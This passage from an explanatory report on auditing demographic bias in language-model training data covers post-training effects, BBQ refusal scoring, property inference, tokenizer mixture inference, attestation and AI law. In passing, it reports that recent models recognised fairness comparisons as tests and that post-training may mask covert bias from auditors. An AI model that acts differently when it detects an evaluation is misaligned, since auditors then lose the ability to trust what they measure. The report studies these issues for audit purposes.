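Here the preference is the average difference in log probability per token between the stereotyped sentence and the other one. For gender in OLMo 2, scrambling reduced the preference from 0.241 to 0.145. Restoring the first-layer activations for the group word raised it to about 0.212, recovering 0.70 of the drop. After post-training, restoring the same activations recovered 0.69 of the drop.

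The results for other layers, types of bias and model families were also similar before and after post-training. Activations from the base model worked in the post-trained model, and vice versa. In the first layer, exchanging them changed recovery by at most 0.024. Post-training therefore left the model's internal handling of these stereotypes largely unchanged.

The preferences changed by between −9% and +14%. The 95% interval excluded zero in only three of the nine comparisons, and the stereotyped preference grew in all three.

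This is good evidence about the models tested, but it may not generalise far. The models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and post-training had hardly altered them. The typical similarity between the versions' weights (the model's internal numbers) was 0.987 to 0.9999, where 1 means that the two sets of weights point in the same direction. Heavier post-training might change more. Scrambling the group word also removed only 40% of OLMo 2's gender preference. Some of the remaining preference may reflect which sentence is more natural English, whatever group it mentions, although the scrambling may not have hidden the word completely.

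### When a model declines to answer

Post-training can also teach a model to avoid a question. Avoidance is often the right response, but it can hide a skew from an auditor. BBQ, another test that Yahia and colleagues used, describes two people, such as a janitor and a scientist, and asks which of them failed classes in high school. If the text does not say, the correct answer is that it can't be determined. The bias score for such questions is

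(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

where the stereotyped share is the proportion of stereotyped choices among the answers that name a person. Suppose a model declines to guess 95% of the time but picks the stereotyped person in 90% of the remaining cases. Its score is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. A model that always guesses, and picks the stereotyped person 52% of the time, also scores 0.04. The first model is much safer for someone who asks this question. But it might be the more biased of the two when a task forces it to choose, as a request for a story does. An auditor should report how often a model declines separately from the skew in its other answers.

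A near-zero score can also come from a model that is not really answering the questions. Yahia and colleagues found that the smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters, even after post-training. BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, so this preference gives a score near zero and makes the models look fair. The same models favoured stereotypes when scoring sentences.

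Other tests don't name the group. Gadhia and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 and 2025 as suggesting that post-training changes how bias is expressed without removing the underlying associations. One of them, by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), reports that models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. A prompt written in a dialect contains no racial term to signal a bias test, so a model trained to respond carefully to such terms may respond less carefully without them. This matters for testing current assistants because the recent models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested usually recognised comparisons between applicants as fairness tests.

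### Does bias have to be removed in pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervening during pretraining rather than relying on post-training. They have good evidence that these stereotypes form in pretraining and that ordinary post-training leaves many of them in place. They also cite a 2025 study in which Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky traced models' cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) mainly to pretraining.

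But a developer can reduce a skew long after it forms. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining. Biderman and colleagues reduced a similar preference by editing only the data in the last 7%, when the preference would already have formed. Although they made this edit during pretraining, it amounted to further training of a nearly finished model. They also cite earlier studies that had some success reducing gender bias by fine-tuning models on balanced data.

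The post-training that Yahia and colleagues examined did not remove these particular stereotypes, but none of it was meant to, so the result is weak evidence about what a deliberate attempt could achieve. Their own pretraining comparison did not produce a reliable remedy either, since most of the 25 recipes led to similar scores.

The claim also depends on what counts as removing the skew. In stories about workers, post-training tripled the odds of a female character in OLMo 3, and in the earlier OLMo 7B it turned a shortage of women relative to the corpus into a surplus of 27 percentage points. Neither change was a correction towards women's share of the workforce or the corpus, and in both models the most male-dominated jobs stayed mostly male. So post-training can change a group's overall share of the responses far more easily than it changes which occupations the group appears in.

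A fairer comparison would start from one base model and one set of edited documents. Some runs would add those documents late in pretraining and others during post-training, with the same number of tokens in each. Researchers could then compare the resulting models on sentence probabilities, open-ended stories and prompts that only hint at a demographic group.

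## What can be tested, and what must be disclosed, when the training data is not public?

Developers of the strongest language models treat their pretraining data as a trade secret, so an outside auditor usually has to work without the full corpus. The table shows what each level of access allows.

| Access | What the auditor can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | Shares, associations, tone and rare combinations, for each source | Detection errors |
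| Random sample | Shares and common associations, with a margin of error | Too few documents about small groups |
| Developer's summary | Published shares against a reference distribution | No check on how the developer counted |
| Model only | Skew in the responses, and rough estimates of some proportions in the data | No documents to count |

If a developer's summary reports that women appear in 40% of all documents, the auditor can calculate how far that share is from any reference share. But the auditor also needs the list of words used to identify women and the denominator of the percentage, as Meta's percentages for Llama 2 showed. The auditor can't test any association that the summary leaves out.

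A developer asked for a sample of its training data may pick flattering documents. One safeguard is for the developer to publish a hash of every document, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is altered. The auditor then picks documents at random, and the developer hands them over for the auditor to check against the hashes. A developer unwilling to release any text could instead run the auditor's counting program and return only the totals.

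An auditor who has only the model can't treat its responses as a stand-in for the training data, because decoding and later training change the responses. Researchers have still recovered some of the data's proportions from a model alone.

### Estimating a proportion from responses

Property inference means estimating a statistic of the training data, such as the share of patients who are women, from a model's behaviour. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested it on ChatDoctor, a set of conversations between patients and doctors. They fine-tuned models on 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, then tried to recover that share. Their simpler method has four steps:

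1. Write a prompt that resembles the start of a training conversation, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question."
2. Have the model continue it 2,000 times.
3. Have GPT-4o label the patient in each continuation as female, male or unclear, and discard the unclear ones.
4. Calculate the female share, and average it over three such prompts.

The other method relies on word frequencies. The researchers trained at least 35 "shadow models" on similar conversations, with known female shares from 20% to 80%. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the share from how often words such as "his" and "female" appear in the shadow models' responses, and applied it to the target model's responses. This method requires similar data and knowledge of how the developer fine-tuned the target model.

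The table shows the average error in percentage points. Some models learned to predict the whole conversation and others only the doctor's answers.

| Base model | Whole conversation, simple method | Whole conversation, word frequencies | Answers only, simple method | Answers only, word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

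Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points. Both methods easily beat that when the model was trained on whole conversations. When it was trained only on the answers, the simple method did worse than guessing, because such training does little to change the patients the model generates. When the true share of female patients was 30%, the estimate for Llama 1 was about 67%, which reflected the base model rather than the fine-tuning data, since 64% of the patients it generated before any fine-tuning were female.

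The word-frequency method also depends on the auditor's assumptions. Huang and colleagues tested this on models that had learned only from the answers. When the shadow models used a different base model from the target, the error at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20, which is again no better than guessing 50%.

An error of a few percentage points can also be too large when a property is rare. Childbirth came up in 10.6% of the conversations, and the estimate for Llama 3 was off by 4.6 percentage points even when the model was trained on whole conversations. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned childbirth in only 0.3% of its responses, and the researchers suspect that safety training had suppressed the topic.

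The same technique is also a privacy attack, which is how Huang and colleagues present it. A hospital may not want outsiders to learn how many of its patients have HIV, and a company may not want competitors to know that most of its customers have low incomes. The group later developed a defence, described in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026). It uses preference training to push the share of female patients in a model's responses towards 50%, whatever the share in the data. With whole-conversation training, the simple method's error rose from 3.5 to 17.4 points, while the quality of the medical answers hardly changed. The word-frequency method still worked fairly well, with an error of 6.9 points, because the defence had not removed every trace of the original text.

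The researchers acknowledge that a developer could use this defence to hide demographic bias in training data. Post-training that balances the genders in a model's responses for fairness would make the data harder to audit in the same way, even if the developer did not intend to hide anything.

### Can this work for a pretraining corpus?

Those experiments used small fine-tuning sets on a single subject. For pretraining data, the closest method estimates the mix of sources, such as web pages, books and code. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, first train a classifier on 5,000 documents from each source and measure how often it confuses one source with another. They then have the target model write text from neutral prompts, classify that text, and correct the results for the known confusions:

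observed share of source j = sum over sources i of (true share of i × probability that the classifier labels i as j)

They solve these equations for the true shares. With two categories, this is the correction for detection errors described earlier.

The researchers tested the method on models of 1 to 65 billion parameters whose developers had published the mix of training data. They scored it by overlap, which is 1 minus the total variation distance. With six broad sources, the overlap was 94% to 95% for OLMo 1B and two sizes of Llama 1. It was 62% to 66% with the 17 categories of The Pile, and 30% with 87 programming languages.

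An estimate can overlap closely with the true data mix and still be far off for small categories. For OLMo 3, the overlap was 86%, but the method estimated the share of books at 3.4% when it was 12.6%, and the share of Wikipedia at 8.3% when it was 0.04%. For OLMo 2, the overlap was 89.2%. Because 95.5% of that model's data came from the web, guessing that all of it did would have given an overlap of 95.5%.

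Demographic groups would be harder to separate than sources. The method assumes that every document belongs to exactly one category and that the categories differ in their text. Documents about women and men share most of their vocabulary, and many documents mention both. Google filtered C4 from Common Crawl, and when Luo and colleagues tried to separate it from the rest of Common Crawl, the overlap for one Llama model dropped from 95% to 42%. They also warn that heavy post-training may distort the estimates, and outsiders can usually use only the post-trained assistant version of a commercial model.

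In a more encouraging experiment, they trained small models on data in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the text was toxic, and estimated the shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. So the method can estimate the share of a distinctive kind of text to within about three percentage points. That might be accurate enough to detect a large gap between two common groups, but it is too imprecise for a group with a 1% share.

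### Reading the mix of languages from a tokenizer

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also carries information about the data used to build it. Developers often publish it even when the model is closed, so that customers can estimate their costs. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (roughly, letters), finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text, and merges it into one token. It then recounts and merges the new most frequent pair, and may repeat this tens of thousands of times or more. The tokenizer stores the merges in the order they were made.

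Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realised that the order reveals the mix of languages. Suppose that "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 letters in English and twice in Spanish, while "os" occurs 6 times in English and 20 times in Spanish. If the share of English is α, "th" is the more frequent pair only when

30α + 2(1 − α) > 6α + 20(1 − α)

which means that α is above 43%. A tokenizer that merged "th" first must therefore have come from text that was more than 43% English. Another pair might show that the share was below 50%. The researchers count pairs in sample text for each language, replay the merges, and collect one such inequality for every competing pair at every step. They then use linear programming, a standard method for problems of this kind, to find the shares that violate the inequalities least. Some violation is unavoidable because their sample text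 is not the text the developer used.

In tests on tokenizers built from known mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, because these texts share most of their vocabulary. The error also depends on the sample text. With ten languages, it grew from about 0.02 to 1.7 points when the tokenizers were built from general web text but the researchers counted pairs in Wikipedia.

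They also applied the method to commercial tokenizers, and estimated that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5's. However, the data used for a tokenizer can differ from the pretraining data. For the first Llama model, they estimated that books made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's data, while Meta reported 4.5% for pretraining. Llama 3's tokenizer extends the one from GPT-3.5, so its first 100,000 merges reflect OpenAI's choices.

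Hayase and colleagues suggest that auditors could use the method to find under-represented languages. It does not measure demographic groups, and language is a poor substitute for them. For instance, the share of text in Yoruba does not show how English text portrays Yoruba people.

### Proving a share without showing the data

A developer who cooperates can use attestation to prove a claim about the training data without revealing the data, so the auditor doesn't have to infer it from outside. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) compares three attestation designs on small models, such as one that predicts a person's income from census records.

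In the first design, which is property inference with the developer's consent, the developer gives the auditor the model's weights. The auditor trains 1,000 models on data with known demographic shares, then trains a classifier to tell from a model's first layer whether its data had the required share. This worked well at the extremes, such as data with no women, and badly in the middle. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, the classifier accepted only 13% of the models trained on census data that was 40% to 60% women, so most honest developers would have failed. Dishonest developers could often pass by slightly altering the first layer, although training the classifier on altered models made this much harder.

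The second design uses cryptography. The developer splits every number in the data into two parts that each look random. With arithmetic that wraps around at 100, for example, 7 could become 52 and 55, which add up to 107 and wrap around to 7. Two independent servers receive one part each. Together they calculate the group's share and train the model, but neither sees the data. The servers must do the training too, because otherwise a developer could present balanced data and train the model on something else. The result is exact if the servers follow the rules and don't collude. Checking the share took few resources, but training took 18 to 35 minutes and between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes of traffic, for networks with only a few layers.

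The third design combines the two. The auditor starts with the classifier and uses cryptography only to settle appeals from rejected developers and to check a random sample of those who passed. This takes fewer resources than using cryptography every time, but for shares in the middle of the range, so many honest developers fail the classifier step that much of the saving is lost.

More recent work relies on secure hardware, meaning processors that isolate a program from the computer's owner and sign a record of what the program did. *Laminator* (2024) can certify a dataset's gender ratio this way. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models. It hashes the dataset, runs the agreed calculation, and signs the hash together with the result. A second signed record can show that a model was trained on data with the same hash.

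Chantasantitam and colleagues calculated the distribution of an attribute across BookCorpus, a collection of novels of about five gigabytes, in 5.7 hours, and the proof added almost no time. At that speed, one machine would need more than a year to process 10 terabytes of text, but 1,000 machines could do it in about half a day. Certifying an attribute's distribution in a pretraining corpus therefore looks feasible. Certifying that a particular model was trained on that corpus is harder. The largest model whose pretraining they certified was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and they leave training across many machines to future work. The proof also assumes that the hardware is sound and that nobody physically tampers with it.

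Cryptography does not yet let auditors test secret training data for demographic bias. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proving the full training of a large model takes too much computation to be practical. They instead prove properties of a finished model from its behaviour on texts that the auditor picks after the developer has committed to the model. This method could certify that a secret model's responses are skewed, but not that its training data is.

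None of these studies demonstrated a demographic audit at the scale of a modern pretraining corpus. Even a perfect proof would show only that a program ran correctly. If the program counts "female" and "male" but not "she" and "he", the result will be misleading even though the proof is valid, so the auditor and the developer have to agree on the descriptors first.

### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the rule that comes closest to requiring an audit of this kind. It requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups the system is meant to be used on. Developers must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent and reduce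 them.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act binds providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. A general-purpose language model is not high-risk in itself. If a company builds a hiring tool on another firm's model without training a model itself, Article 10's data requirements apply only to the company's test data. The article does not specify a test, a threshold or demographic shares. Its reference population is the one the system will serve.

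These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026. The regulation has been in force since 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

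General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act, which requires their providers to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the types and approximate amounts of data, the main public datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most text, but it does not require the shares of demographic groups. An auditor could still collect a comparable sample of pages from the listed domains and count demographic descriptors in it, though the counts would not reflect the developer's filtering.

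California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. Developers must give the datasets' sources, approximate size, collection period and any cleaning, and state whether they include personal information or synthetic data, but they don't have to mention any demographic group.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and other attributes, including when they select training data, and to improve the data's diversity. Regulators can demand an explanation of the data's sources, size and types, but the public has no such right. Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of listed problems,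 including discriminatory content. A corpus in which 5% of items had such problems would almost never pass. Reviewers don't check for missing groups, though, so a corpus that never mentioned a minority could pass.

None of these rules requires a developer to publish demographic shares. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill that the United States Congress did not pass, came closer. Duddu and colleagues quote the bill, which would have required companies to record how representative a dataset was and how they had measured this, including "the distribution of the population".

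### Guidance and standards

Australia's standard for government agencies is more specific about method than these laws. *Statement 19* requires agencies to measure how representative a dataset is and manage bias in it. It directs them to consider people who belong to several groups at once, and lists statistical testing among the techniques they can use. It describes such testing as "determining the likelihood of the population being accurately represented in the data", which is the misreading of p-values discussed earlier. The standard gives no reference shares, so agencies have to choose and defend their own.

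The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, includes a test for dataset diversity and coverage. The guide is an incubator project, still at an early stage of development, and developers don't have to follow it.

International standards offer definitions and measures that regulators and contracting parties can adopt. ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes sources of bias in AI systems and ways to assess them, and ISO/IEC 5259-2 defines measures of data quality, including how balanced and representative a dataset is. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards on bias and dataset quality to support the AI Act. These could matter more than the wording of Article 10, because a company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for the Act is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

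### Measuring groups without collecting sensitive data

To find out whether a dataset under-represents a religion, someone has to record which people in it belong to that religion. European data protection law generally prohibits processing information about religion, ethnicity, health or sexual orientation without a specific exception, but this prohibition does not cover gender or age. An auditor in Europe therefore faces fewer legal obstacles to counting women than to counting Muslims or gay people.

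The AI Act as adopted in 2024 let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data as an exception, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not suffice. They had to restrict access to the data, could not pass it on, and had to delete it once they had corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission originally proposed letting organisations that use high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases too, as described in Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. DLA Piper reports that a separate proposal on data and privacy rules was still before the EU's legislators in July 2026, so the terms may change again.

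The severity of the conflict depends on how the auditor counts. An auditor can count the documents that contain the word "Muslim" without making a list of Muslims, but guessing the religion of named people from their names creates such a list, and some of the guesses will be wrong. Lucy and colleagues avoided such guesses, so their study can't show whether filters remove more text by Black authors.

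Developers can publish totals without exposing anyone by using differential privacy, a standard technique that adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell whether a particular record is in the data. For a count of documents, the noise can come from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 documents. That makes no practical difference to a count of a million, but it would obscure the count of four documents about older female surgeons from a small minority in the earlier example. Protecting a person who appears in many documents would take more noise. The combinations of attributes that a corpus is most likely to lack are therefore also the hardest to report on safely.
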